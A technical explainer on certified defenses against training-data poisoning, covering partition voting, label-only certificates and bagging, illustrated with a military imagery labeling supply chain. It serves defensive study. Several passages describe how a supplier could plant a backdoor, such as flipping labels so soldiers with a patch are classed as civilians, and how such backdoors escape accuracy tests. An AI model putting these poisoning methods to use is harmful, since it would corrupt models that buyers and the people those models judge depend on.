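# Certified defenses against training-data poisoning and backdoors in contractor-supplied models

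## How training data reaches a military model, and what a poisoning certificate promises

Data poisoning is tampering with a machine-learning model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. An attacker may add or remove samples, or alter samples or their labels. The attacker needs access to only some of the training data, not to the model itself. Data for a military model can pass through a long chain of sources and suppliers, including satellites and aircraft, commercial imagery vendors, labeling firms and their subcontractors, and often another company that supplies a partly trained model. *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco, 2026) describes data corruption as a military strategy that the rise of AI analysis has made possible.

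A poisoning certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a model would give the same answer on a particular input, such as one photograph, even if someone had tampered with up to a stated number of training samples. Many methods provide this guarantee by training a large number of models on separate parts of the data and having them vote on the answer. How useful the guarantee is to a defense buyer depends on who could have tampered, at which step, and with how many samples.

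### From the sensor to the trained model

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) turns imagery into maps and intelligence for military commanders and policymakers. Its Maven program uses computer vision models to find, classify and track objects in images and video. In *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp* (2026), NGA's director told Congress that analysts use Maven to detect objects automatically and that the agency's data volume will more than triple by fiscal year 2032.

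Models of this kind learn from labels, which people make by marking an object in an image and recording what it is. NGA buys labels through a contract named Sequoia, which it described as its largest data labeling effort to date when it opened the competition (NGA, 2024). It awarded the contract on September 25, 2025 to Enabled Intelligence, a company in Falls Church, Virginia, with a ceiling of $708.3 million (NGA, *Contract Announcements*). The contract runs for three years with one four-year option (Washington Technology, *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract*, 2025). In July 2024 NGA had given Scale AI a one-year, $24 million bridge contract for Maven's labels. Naming these companies implies no suspicion of them. Sequoia is a useful example because its public record shows how many parties can handle a training set.

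The government collects some imagery with its own satellites and aircraft and buys more from commercial operators. NGA (2025) also lists open sources, including photographs from social media, where anyone can post. Not everything NGA collects becomes training data, but whatever does is only as trustworthy as its source. Curation, the next step, means choosing which images go into a training set, and both government staff and outsiders can do it. More than 200 users from government, industry and universities can train models on NGA's shared store of 1.4 million images, many of them from commercial satellite companies.

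Enabled Intelligence is the prime contractor for labeling. Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* (2025) names its partners as BAE Systems, Vantor, Whiteboard Federal "and others", so the public list of firms is incomplete. Enabled Intelligence's annotators work in the United States and include former military personnel and geospatial analysts, according to Lagonsin's *Seekr & Enabled Intelligence tie up on AI data scrutiny* (2026).

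People no longer do all of this work. In August 2026 the software company Seekr joined as a subcontractor to build AI agents for both labeling and quality assurance, according to Intelligence Community News' *Enabled Intelligence partners with Seekr on NGA, other IC contracts*. Edwards (2026) reported in *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA* that the arrangement includes programs run by NGA. A fault or hidden rule in a labeling agent can affect every image the agent handles, so it could poison more samples than a dishonest annotator, who can spoil only the labels they work on. The same subcontractor may also supply the check on the agent's work. The government produces labels too. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes efforts to convert analysts' recorded observations into labels and to explore synthetic labeling.

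Developers usually adapt a pre-trained model, one that has already learned from a large general dataset, instead of training a new one. NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, said in May 2026 that the agency "neither has the time nor the expertise" to build frontier models from scratch and asked industry to fill the gap (SpaceWatch.Global, *GEOINT 2026*, 2026). Such an agency depends on training data that it did not gather and may never see. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can both lead to malicious activity, including remote code execution.

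Final training fits the pre-trained model to the labeled imagery, and either NGA or a contractor may perform it. NGA describes itself as a producer of models and plans to deliver them to the military services. Enabled Intelligence and Seekr announced a partnership that covers both model development and labeling. ExecutiveGov's *NGA Expands Access to Commercial Vendors for Satellite Data, AI Analytics* reports that the agency increasingly buys data and analytics from private companies instead of developing systems in house.

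When NGA buys finished analysis, the vendor may control nearly the whole chain. Maxar (2025) announced an order to supply the agency with machine-made detections of aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars. Maxar Intelligence, now called Vantor, is also a partner on Sequoia, and in 2024 NGA awarded it a contract of about $359 million to deliver commercial imagery. One firm can therefore sell the images, help label them and run its own models on similar images, so a buyer worried about a single supplier has to consider all of these roles together.

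The government itself performs the last step, acceptance. In September 2024, NGA launched a pilot to accredit AI models, in which it evaluates how a program develops and tests them (NGA 2024).

### Label flips, backdoors and triggers

A saboteur's options depend on the step they control. An imagery vendor can add, withhold or alter pictures. A labeling firm can carry out a label flip, which changes a sample's label but not the sample itself. Either may just want to make the model worse overall. A more worrying aim for a military buyer is a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger.

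IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, has run a program since 2019 on detecting backdoors, which it calls Trojans. Its *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) describes a model that sorts people into possible soldiers and civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An adversary could give the model a backdoor so that it classifies anyone with a military patch, the trigger, as a civilian. In the poisoned training set, ordinary photographs would have correct labels, while some photographs of soldiers with the patch would be labeled "civilian". Training would fit the model to both patterns.

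Because this trigger already exists in the world, a labeling firm could in principle plant such a backdoor by changing labels alone, if the collection held enough photographs of the patch. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) distinguish these "dirty-label" attacks from "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker adds a trigger to samples and leaves their correct labels in place. An auditor who rechecked every label would not detect a clean-label attack. Abad and colleagues also describe backdoors planted without any poisoned data, by altering the training code or the model's parameters directly, which a guarantee about training data does not cover.

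Ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss backdoors, however they were inserted. In these tests, engineers run the model on images held back from training and report the share it classifies correctly. IARPA points out that a trigger must be rare in normal use, or present only when the adversary wants it, so that the model's everyday behavior raises no suspicion. A rare trigger is also rare in the test images. If five of 10,000 test photographs show the patch, a backdoor that works every time lowers measured accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points, which nobody would notice. If no test photograph shows the patch, the backdoor doesn't lower measured accuracy at all. And if the firm that flipped the training labels also labeled the test set, it could have flipped those five labels too, so that the backdoored answers count as correct.

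Researchers who study backdoors measure clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on normal inputs, and attack success rate, which is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the backdoor works. They can compute the attack success rate because they planted the trigger themselves, but a buyer does not know what trigger to look for.

Checks on label quality offer limited help against poisoning. Enabled Intelligence states a labeling accuracy of 95%. If that allows one label in twenty to be wrong, a delivery of 100,000 labels can contain 5,000 errors and still meet the standard, so counting errors would not expose 200 deliberately flipped labels.

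### From tested defenses to guarantees

Most defenses against backdoors are empirical, meaning that their inventors test them on known attacks and report how often they work. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) point out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that the space of possible attacks is close to limitless, so success against known attacks cannot show that a defense will withstand a new one. Abad and colleagues later reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that over 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (tiny color photographs in ten classes), and that hardly any were tested against an attacker who knew about the defense. When they retested a selection of the defenses on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, performance dropped substantially.

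Steinhardt and colleagues wanted a statement about every attack of a given size. Their defender first discards outliers, meaning training points too far from the center of their class, and then fits a simple classifier to the rest. The attacker knows the method and the clean data, and may add poisoned points amounting to a fraction ε of the clean set. Write θ for any setting of the classifier's parameters, and "loss" for the numerical penalty on its errors. Then the attacker cannot push the average loss of the trained classifier much above

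U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any point that passes the filter).

The filter limits how much harm one poisoned point can do, and ε limits how many there are. Every θ gives a valid ceiling, so Steinhardt and colleagues search for the θ that gives the lowest one. The ceiling is approximate because it assumes that the dataset is large enough for training loss to track test loss, and that discarding outliers barely changes what the model learns from the clean data.

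A classifier trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s had a certified error of at most 7% with 30% poisoned data added. That figure requires a filter that knows the true class centers, so the buyer would have to trust whoever supplied them. When the filter estimated the centers from the poisoned data instead, the same amount of poison raised the error to 40%. On a set of film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% even with the true centers.

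A limit on average error also doesn't guarantee that the model will correctly classify a soldier wearing the patch. If such soldiers appear in 1% of images, a model can misclassify every one of them and still have an average error far below 7%. A buyer who fears a backdoor needs a guarantee about the individual photograph the analyst is examining.

### What the certificate covers

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives guarantees against training-data poisoning. Let T be the training set that the suppliers delivered, and let g(T, x) be the model's answer on input x after training on T. A certificate with radius ρ for x states that g(U, x) = g(T, x) for every training set U that differs from T by at most ρ. The buyer need not know which samples are bad. If the suppliers' tampering stayed within ρ, the untampered set is one of the sets U, so training on it would have given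 the same answer. This holds for any attack method or trigger, provided that whoever trains the model follows the specified procedure. The buyer must therefore trust that party fully, but must trust the data suppliers only to keep any tampering within ρ.

The certified radius is the largest ρ that the method can prove for an input. Levine and Feizi measure the difference between two datasets by the symmetric difference, the number of insertions plus deletions that turn one into the other. Altering a sample or flipping its label counts as two, because it is equivalent to one deletion and one insertion. A radius of nine therefore covers nine inserted images but only four altered ones. Some certificates cover only label flips and count each flip as one. Their radii are larger, but they hold only if nobody has tampered with the images themselves, which means trusting everyone who collected and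 selected the images and suspecting only the labelers.

Each certificate applies to a single input, including any trigger in it. A certificate for a photograph of a soldier with the patch guarantees that tampering within the radius did not change the model's answer. A certificate for the same soldier without the patch does not cover the photograph with it, so the buyer has to compute certificates on the images the model receives in use.

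The certificate guarantees that a limited amount of poisoning would not change the model's answer, but the answer may be wrong. Suppose the honest training data contain few winter scenes and the model classifies a snow-covered truck as a building. The certificate for that image can have a large radius, but it proves only that a small amount of poisoning did not cause the mistake. Mistakes caused by honest labeling errors can be certified in the same way.

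For this reason researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are classified correctly and certified at a given amount of poisoning. If a model classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly, and 55 of those 80 have a certified radius of at least four, its certified accuracy at four is 55%. Certified accuracy falls as the amount of poisoning grows, and the amount at which it reaches 50% is the median certified radius. To compute either number, the buyer needs correct test labels from someone other than the suspected supplier.

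## Splitting the training data so that each bad sample costs one vote

Deep Partition Aggregation limits the damage a bad sample can do by using each sample to train only one model. The trainer divides the training data into k non-overlapping partitions and trains a separate base model on each. All k base models classify each input, and the class with the most votes becomes the answer. Because each sample is in exactly one partition, it can change at most one vote. To change the answer, an attacker has to change enough votes to overturn the winning class's lead, which can be calculated from the vote counts.

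### Assigning samples and training the base models

Levine and Feizi assign each sample to a partition using a hash, a fixed function that turns the sample into a whole number. The remainder when that number is divided by k gives the partition. For images, they add up the pixel values, so with k = 50, an image whose pixels sum to 1,204,317 goes to partition 17. Their only strict requirement is that the hash depend on nothing but the sample itself, so that adding, removing or reordering other samples cannot change its partition. If the trainer instead assigned images in the order they arrived, the first to partition 1, the next to partition 2, and so on, an attacker could insert one image at the front of the file and push every later image into a different partition, changing the training data for every base model.

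Training also has to be deterministic, so that the same partition always produces the same model. Neural networks normally start from random parameters and process their samples in random order, so two networks trained on identical data can classify a difficult image differently. With that randomness, models trained on untouched partitions might change their votes too, and nobody could bound the number of changed votes. Levine and Feizi sort the samples in each partition before training and fix the random seed using the partition's number.

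No base model may use anything computed from the whole training set. Levine and Feizi found that training code they had borrowed rescaled images using constants calculated from the entire training set, even when it trained on a small subset. One inserted image would have shifted those constants for every base model, if only slightly, which is enough to break the proof. They fixed this by calculating the constants separately for each partition. A similar problem arises when all the base models start from the same pre-trained model. A backdoor in that model could affect every vote, and the certificate would not account for it, so the buyer has to trust whoever supplied the model as well as whoever runs the training.

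### The certified radius

Write n_c for the number of base models that vote for class c on the input. Classes have numbers, and in a tie the class with the smaller number wins. If c is the winning class, the certified radius is

ρ = floor( ( n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of ( n_c′ + [c′ < c] ) ) / 2 ),

where [c′ < c] equals 1 if the rival class c′ would win a tie and 0 if it would not, and "floor" means rounding down. The unit is insertions plus deletions.

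If a training set differs from the delivered one by at most ρ insertions and deletions, at most ρ partitions differ, because each change affects only one partition. The other partitions are identical, and because training is deterministic, their base models vote as before. The winner can therefore lose at most ρ votes and a rival can gain at most ρ, which narrows the lead by at most 2ρ. According to the formula, the lead over every rival was at least 2ρ, or at least 2ρ + 1 if that rival wins ties, so the winner stays the same.

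Suppose k = 50 and the input is a photograph of a truck. Thirty base models vote "truck", 11 vote "building", and the other nine votes are split among other classes. Ties go to "building", so the radius is floor((30 − 12) / 2) = 9. If nine votes changed from "truck" to "building", the count would be 21 to 20 and "truck" would still win. A tenth change would make it 20 to 21, and "building" would win.

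A radius of nine covers only four altered images. Altering an image's pixels usually changes its hash, so the old version disappears from one partition, the new version appears in another, and two base models may change their votes. Label flips are easier to withstand than the symmetric difference suggests. A hash of pixel values ignores the label, so a relabeled image stays in its partition and can change only one base model's vote, and the same vote count covers nine label flips.

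The tie-breaking rule affects the radius only when the gap between the two vote counts is even. If the vote had been 30 to 12, nine changed votes would produce a tie, so the radius would be nine if "truck" won ties and eight if "building" did.

The formula is pessimistic because it allows for every bad sample landing in a different partition, all of those partitions having voted for the winner, and a single sample being enough to take over a base model. Real attacks will rarely meet all three conditions. The certificate would hold even if attackers could choose which base model each bad sample reaches. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, mention a common misunderstanding on this point. Some researchers assume that attackers can easily make this choice because the hash is a sum of pixels. Wang and Feizi still suggest a better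 hash, which multiplies each pixel by a random weight before adding. If the trainer kept the weights secret, suppliers couldn't predict where a sample would go.

No radius can exceed k/2, because changing half the votes can overturn even a unanimous result. Larger certificates therefore need more partitions, which leaves each base model with less training data. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's average base model classified 56% of test images correctly with 50 partitions and 23% with 1,000. Voting recovered some of the lost accuracy, bringing the combined models to 70% with 50 partitions and 45% with 1,000.

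### Reading the guarantee backwards

A certificate applies whether the buyer's data is already poisoned or is clean and gets poisoned later. If the data is already poisoned and the tampering was within the radius, the clean data would have given the same answer. This holds because the proof compares two training sets and does not depend on which one is clean, and the number of insertions and deletions between them is the same in either direction.

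An attacker can poison the data so heavily that the wrong answer comes with a large and reassuring radius. In the truck example, suppose the clean data would have produced the 30 to 11 vote for "truck". A supplier inserts 15 bad images, each of which switches a different base model from "truck" to "building". The buyer now sees 26 votes for "building" and 15 for "truck", which gives a radius of floor((26 − 15) / 2) = 5. The certificate is still correct, because it guarantees only that the clean data would also have produced "building" if the supplier had made five changes or fewer, and the supplier made 15.

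Whenever an attack changes the answer, it must have made more changes than the radius the buyer then computes, because otherwise the theorem would be false. So if the buyer has good reason to think that the suppliers made at most r changes, it should act only on answers with a radius of at least r and send the rest to an analyst. No attack within that limit can then make the buyer act on a changed answer.

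The buyer cannot infer r from the votes. A radius of five may mean that somebody poisoned the data, or that the photograph is blurred and the base models disagree about it. The buyer has to estimate r from other information, such as who could edit the files and how many they could edit. If one supplier provided a fifth of the images and could have tampered with all of them, r is in the thousands, and no certificate of this kind will cover it unless the trainer puts all of each supplier's images in one partition instead of distributing them by hash.

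### Inputs that carry a trigger

A certificate must be computed from the live input, including any trigger, and the vote count shows why. Suppose a supplier has inserted 20 poisoned photographs to make the model classify soldiers wearing a patch as civilians. Each photograph has landed in a different partition and planted the backdoor in the base model trained on that partition.

On a test photograph of a soldier without the patch, the 20 compromised models behave normally. The vote is 44 for "soldier" and six for "civilian", so the radius is 19 if ties go to "soldier". When the same soldier wears the patch, the 20 models switch to "civilian", which wins 26 to 24 with a radius of zero.

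A buyer who computed certificates only on a clean test set would have seen large radii and learned nothing about the backdoor, because the compromised models vote differently only when the patch is in the image. Computing certificates on live inputs requires no retraining, since the system only counts the votes on each new image, but all 50 base models must be available wherever the system runs. The buyer can't count the votes if the contractor delivers a single combined model or an interface that returns only the winning class.

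The certificate also applies only to the photograph with the patch in it. It guarantees that base models trained on clean data would give the same answer to that photograph, but not that their answer would be the same without the patch. A large patch that hides most of the uniform might mislead a model trained on clean data too, and the wrong answer could then have a large radius. Wang and Feizi state that voting over partitions protects against backdoors provided the trigger would not succeed without poisoned training data. Guarantees that limit the effect of the trigger itself need other methods, mostly based on added noise.

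Wang and Feizi also tested attacks beyond the certified range. They used a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Their trigger was a black square, 16 pixels wide, in the middle of the image, and the poisoned training images all had the label of one target class. They then put the square on every test image and recorded how often the answer was the target class.

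| Poisoned training images | Attack success, single model | Attack success, 16 partitions |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.27% | 22.51% |
| 64 | 85.22% | 56.71% |
| 128 | 95.04% | 83.50% |
| 384 | 98.27% | 97.25% |

With 16 partitions the radius cannot exceed eight, and 32 altered images already count as 64 changes, so every row of the table is far outside what a certificate could cover. Voting still helped, up to a point. Wang and Feizi attribute this to what they call poisoning overfitting, in which an attack works less well on a smaller training set even when the percentage of poison stays the same. When 32 poisoned images are spread over 16 partitions, each base model trains on about two of them, which is often too few for it to learn the trigger.

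Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 52.53% for the single model to 18.29% for the 16 partitions, which is too low for deployment. The benefit had also almost disappeared by 384 poisoned images, or 0.03% of the training set.

### When only the labels are suspect

If the buyer trusts the images and suspects only the labels, much larger certificates are possible. Levine and Feizi call their method for this case Semi-Supervised Deep Partition Aggregation (SS-DPA). As in the general method, each base model gets the labels of only one partition, but here it can learn from all the images, because the images themselves are assumed to be clean.

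In practice, the trainer first fits one network, once, to all the unlabeled images, using a task that needs no labels. For handwritten digits, the task was to predict how far an image had been rotated. The network learns to turn an image into a list of useful features. Each base model is then a small classifier that takes those features as input and learns from the labels in its own partition.

With 1,000 partitions of CIFAR-10, each base model has only 50 labels. The average base model classified 76% of test images correctly, compared with 23% when it learned from its 50 images alone. The radius formula is the same, except that the radius is now measured in label flips. Half of the test images were correctly classified and certified against 392 flips.

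SS-DPA also does not need a hash. The trainer sorts the images by pixel values and assigns them to partitions in turn, which makes the partitions equal in size. A hash makes some partitions larger than others, and having too few samples hurts one base model more than having extra samples helps another. On handwritten digits with 3,000 partitions, sorting modestly raised the median certified radius, from 606 flips to 645.

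An extreme case shows where these large numbers come from. Levine and Feizi took the 13,007 training images of handwritten 1s and 7s, sorted them without labels into two clusters by similarity, and then gave each base model the label of just one image. A base model assigns that label to every image in the same cluster and the opposite label to all others. Together the base models classified 95.5% of test images correctly, and each of those correct answers was certified against 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the training labels. The certificates could be this large because clustering had already separated the two digits, so the labels were needed only to identify which cluster was which.

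In the same example, the certificate depends on the set of images staying fixed. If an attacker inserts a single new image, every image after it in the sorted order moves to a different partition, and the shared features change as well. All the base models may then vote differently, so the certificate no longer applies at all.

So the buyer has to trust whoever trained the feature network and the base models, as well as everyone who handled the images. An SS-DPA certificate suits an agency that collects its own imagery and sends it out for labeling. It suits less well when one company both supplies and labels imagery, as on NGA's Sequoia contract, where a partner in the labeling work also sells the agency commercial imagery. The agency could check that labelers returned exactly the images it sent them, but that would not reveal images altered earlier, and the guarantee does not cover clean-label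 backdoors.

### Overlapping partitions and a second round of voting

Later work by Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, aims to prove stronger guarantees from much the same training data. It lets the base models share samples, so a bad sample can reach several of them. The trainer splits the data into k × d small parts and, following a fixed rule, copies each part into d of the k × d training sets. Each base model trains on one set of d parts, so it still sees about 1/k of the data, and each sample still reaches 1/k of the base models.

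The advantage is that the buyer can check how the base models that share a part actually vote. In a small example from Wang and colleagues, the original method has six base models, of which three vote "cat" and the other three vote "dog", "deer" and "bird". One bad sample can turn a "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which ties the two at two votes each. Finite Aggregation has 12 base models voting in the same proportions, so six vote "cat" and two vote for each of the others. Every small part feeds two neighboring base models, and in this example no two neighbors both vote "cat". A single bad sample can therefore remove at most one "cat" vote while adding two "dog" votes, and "cat" still wins five to four.

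The damage from a small part of the training data is the most that changing it could reduce the winning class's lead over a given rival. Each base model that uses the part adds 2 to the damage if it votes for the winner, 1 if it votes for a third class, and 0 if it already votes for the rival. A certificate covers m insertions or deletions if, for every rival, the m largest damage totals add up to no more than the winner's lead, minus one vote if the rival wins ties. The original method must assume 2 for every model that uses the part.

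The improvement is small. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, certified accuracy rose from 46.44% to 50.31% at ten insertions or deletions, and by about half a percentage point at 20. The largest gain across the three benchmarks was 4.77 points, on German traffic signs. Accuracy on clean data stayed about the same, but the trainer has to train 1,600 base models instead of 50.

Certified accuracy is also pessimistic because it is calculated as if the attacker could use the whole budget on a different set of bad samples for each test image, although samples that would change one answer may not change another. Wang and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10 with 50 ordinary partitions and a single insertion or deletion. They found that 67.85% of test images were individually certified and correct, while no single change could push accuracy over the whole test set below 68.79%. The gap is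 under one point, and computing it for larger budgets quickly becomes impractical.

An improvement that takes less compute leaves the base models alone and changes how the trainer counts their votes. In the truck example, nine of the 50 votes went to classes with no chance of winning, and the formula left them out. A base model gives every class a score and votes for the highest. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round between the two classes with the most votes, in which each base model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. If seven of the nine models score "truck" above "building", the second round ends 37 to 13. An attacker now needs to change 12 votes instead of ten, and the radius could rise from nine to 11.

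It could, because a two-round election gives the attacker more ways to interfere. One is to win the second round directly. Another is to lift two other classes above "truck" in the first round, so that it never reaches the second. The attacker can also choose a different opponent, by lifting some class c past "building" in the first round and then having c beat "truck" in the second. Oddly, that attack may involve taking votes away from the runner-up. Write a for the leading class and b for the runner-up. The smallest number of changes that might alter the answer is then

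min( cost of two classes overtaking a in round one, min over c ≠ a of max( cost of c overtaking b in round one, cost of c beating a in round two ) ),

and the certified radius is one less. The larger of the two costs appears for each c because the same bad samples may serve both purposes. When c is the runner-up itself, the first of these costs is zero. To find the cost of two classes overtaking a together, Rezaei and colleagues work step by step through the ways of dividing the attack, since each vote taken from a and given to one challenger closes that challenger's gap by two and the other's by one.

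Adding the second round to the original partitions required no extra training and raised certified accuracy by up to 4.73 percentage points on handwritten digits and a little over three on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50, it had higher certified accuracy than Finite Aggregation at 15 or more insertions or deletions and used 1/32 of the computation. Accuracy on clean data dropped slightly because the second round counts votes from base models that had already misclassified the image.

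Rezaei and colleagues also report a gain of 27 points over Finite Aggregation, but most of it comes from improving the base models rather than from the election. At an anonymous reviewer's suggestion, they trained several networks on every partition and averaged their scores. With 32 networks per partition and the election's second round, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 20 insertions or deletions was 47.61%, against 19.93% for Finite Aggregation. The second round alone never added more than 3.70 points to these stronger base models. The 27-point gain also looks like an outlier, since accuracy was only 27.47% with 16 networks per partition, and on traffic signs going from 16 to 32 hardly changed the results.

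### Counting how many flips a base model can withstand

All of these methods assume that one bad sample is enough to control a base model's vote. That may be close to true with 1,000 partitions of 50 samples each, but it is very unlikely with ten partitions of 5,000. With only ten models voting, the certified radius also can never exceed five.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, replace the assumption with a calculation. For each base model and each class, they work out how many labels in that model's partition an attacker would have to flip to make it vote for that class. Their method, EnsembleCert, then uses these counts to find the smallest total number of flips that would change the ensemble's answer.

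Suppose ten base models vote seven to three and the winner keeps ties. The older formula gives a certified radius of two label flips. If changing any one of the seven votes takes 40 flips, the radius is much larger. Changing two votes produces only a tie, so the attacker has to change three, which takes 120 flips, and the certified radius is 119. The number of flips needed usually differs between models. Pushing a model toward a third class may also take fewer flips, but it narrows the lead by one vote instead of two. Finding the attacker's best combination is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one picks items with different weights and values, and a computer can solve it quickly at this size.

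In an ordinary neural network, it is hard to tell how a flipped label will affect the result, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues study extremely wide networks. As a network's layers grow wider, training it becomes equivalent to a much simpler procedure, a kernel method, in which every training image has a fixed similarity to the input and the answer depends on a weighted combination of the labels. They also show that with strong enough regularization, which limits how much any one sample can influence the model, a standard classifier of this type gives all training images equal weight regardless of their labels, so each label adds or subtracts a fixed amount.

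The smallest successful attack is now easy to find. Say there are two classes and five training images, which contribute 5, 4, 3, 2 and −1 in favor of the current answer. The total is 13, and the answer changes if the total falls below zero. Flipping an image's label reverses the sign of its contribution. Flipping the label with the largest contribution brings the total down to 3, and flipping the next largest brings it to −5, so the smallest attack takes two flips. This part of the method is called ScaLabelCert, and for a single model it gives the exact number of flips. An earlier method, LabelCert, also did this but was so slow that it was practical only for a few hundred training points, whereas ScaLabelCert can handle all 50,000 in CIFAR-10. When several models vote among more than two classes, ScaLabelCert gives lower and upper limits on the number of flips needed to change each model's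 vote, and these limits nearly coincided in the experiments.

On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of these wide networks with ten partitions had a median certificate of 219 label flips. With 1,000 partitions, where EnsembleCert no longer improves on the older formula, the median for the same kind of network was 173. This comparison is the source of the headline result of up to 26.5% more label flips with a hundredth of the partitions. The difference was much larger on handwritten digits, where the median was 356 flips with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200.

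EnsembleCert's median of 219 flips is well below the best SS-DPA result, the 392 flips that Levine and Feizi certified with 1,000 partitions and a different kind of base model. The 219 is also a median over correctly classified test images only, which is more generous than counting all of them. Mohgaonkar and colleagues do show that heavy partitioning is not always necessary and sometimes does harm, depending on how robust the base models are. With weak regularization, a few flips could sway a base model, so the old assumption was nearly right and more partitions gave larger certificates. With strong regularization, more partitions gave smaller certificates.

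A single wide network trained on all of CIFAR-10, without partitioning, still had some certified answers at 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the training set, whereas Levine and Feizi's ensembles could certify nothing beyond 500. On the task of telling 1s from 7s, a single model kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a poisoning level where the best ensemble of the same models had dropped to zero.

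EnsembleCert has considerable restrictions for a defense buyer. As tested, it covers only label flips, so it needs the same trusted images and features as SS-DPA. The main results are for networks of unlimited width, the only case in which the certificate is exact. On CIFAR-10, the network on top of the image features had a single hidden layer and no nonlinear step, far simpler than a modern image classifier. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tested ordinary finite networks, using a slower method that gives looser bounds on how many label flips it takes to change each vote, and certified accuracy improved substantially there too. But those networks were linear classifiers, and the computation was so demanding that they tried only CIFAR-10 and a small number of partitions.

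Anyone who can see the votes can compute an ordinary partition certificate, but for EnsembleCert the contractor must also supply the training labels and the inner workings of every base model. It is slower too, taking from about five seconds to almost two minutes per CIFAR-10 image depending on the number of partitions, which is awkward when certificates have to be computed on live inputs. The same knapsack calculation could in principle handle altered images if someone could work out how many each base model withstands, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe doing that efficiently as an open problem.

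## Bagging: a certificate from random subsamples

Partitioning lets each sample reach only one base model. Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, instead trains each base model on a small random subsample of the data and has the models vote. Leo Breiman introduced it in 1996 for purposes unrelated to security. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that it also withstands a limited amount of poisoning, whatever algorithm trains the base models. If suppliers have poisoned only a few samples out of many, most small subsamples contain none of them, and the models trained on those subsamples vote as they would have on clean data.

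### From clean subsamples to a certified radius

Suppose suppliers have altered r of the n training samples. To build a subsample, the trainer picks s samples at random, returning each one to the pool before picking the next. Each pick avoids the altered samples with probability 1 − r/n, so the whole subsample avoids them with probability

(1 − r/n)^s.

With n = 50,000, s = 500 and r = 28, this comes to 0.756, so about 24.4% of subsamples would contain at least one altered sample.

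The label probability of a class is the chance that a base model trained on a random subsample votes for that class on the given input. The answer is the class with the largest label probability, and the gap is its lead over the runner-up. In the worst case, every subsample that contains an altered sample used to produce a vote for the winner and now produces one for the runner-up. The winner then loses 24.4 percentage points and the runner-up gains as many, so the gap shrinks by twice that amount. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

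gap > 2 × (1 − (1 − r/n)^s).

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, give the certificate in this form. Solving for r and taking the largest whole number that satisfies the inequality gives the certified radius of Jia and colleagues for altered samples:

r = ceil( n × (1 − (1 − gap/2)^(1/s)) − 1 ),

where "ceil" means rounding up. An altered sample counts once here, whether the attacker changed its pixels, its label or both.

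Suppose a photograph has a label probability of 0.75 for "truck" and 0.25 for "building", so the gap is 0.5. With n = 50,000 and s = 500, the formula gives ceil(28.76 − 1) = 28. With 28 altered images, twice the chance of a poisoned subsample is 0.489, just under the gap. With 29, it is 0.504, which exceeds the gap, so the proof fails.

The radius is also 28 if the attacker mixes alterations, insertions and deletions. It rises to 40 if the attacker can only insert samples. If the attacker can only delete them, it is 69, because deletion removes clean data without adding anything the attacker chose to a subsample. Sampling without replacement changes the formula slightly, but the radius in this example is still 28.

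The certificate covers what *BagFlip* calls trigger-less attacks, in which the attacker modifies the training set but not the input. As with partitions, a buyer worried about backdoors has to compute the certificate on the photograph the model receives in use.

### Small subsamples, large radii

Even a unanimous vote has a gap of only one, so the radius can never exceed about 0.69 × n/s (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). For a training set of 50,000 images in ten classes, the limits are:

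| Subsample size (s) | Images per class, on average | Largest possible radius (altered images) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 688 |
| 100 | 10 | 345 |
| 500 | 50 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 34 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 6 |

Shrinking the subsamples raises the limit, but a network trained on only five trucks recognizes trucks poorly. The votes scatter, the gap narrows, and the actual radius may fall even as the possible radius grows. In tests by Jia and colleagues, larger subsamples gave higher accuracy without poisoning, but certified accuracy dropped faster as poisoning increased.

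Their best-known result is for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 1,000 base models and subsamples of s = 100 images. Certified accuracy was 91.1% when the attacker could alter, insert or delete 100 training images in any combination, which is 0.17% of the 60,000 in the dataset. At that level about 15% of subsamples contain poison, so a test image needs a gap of at least 0.31 to be certified. MNIST is an easy case because ten examples of each digit are enough to train a fairly good base model. On the easier task of telling 1s from 7s, with s = 50, certified accuracy was 96.95% at 50 poisoned images. Earlier methods, which added random noise or used privacy techniques while training every model on the full dataset, certified nothing at that level.

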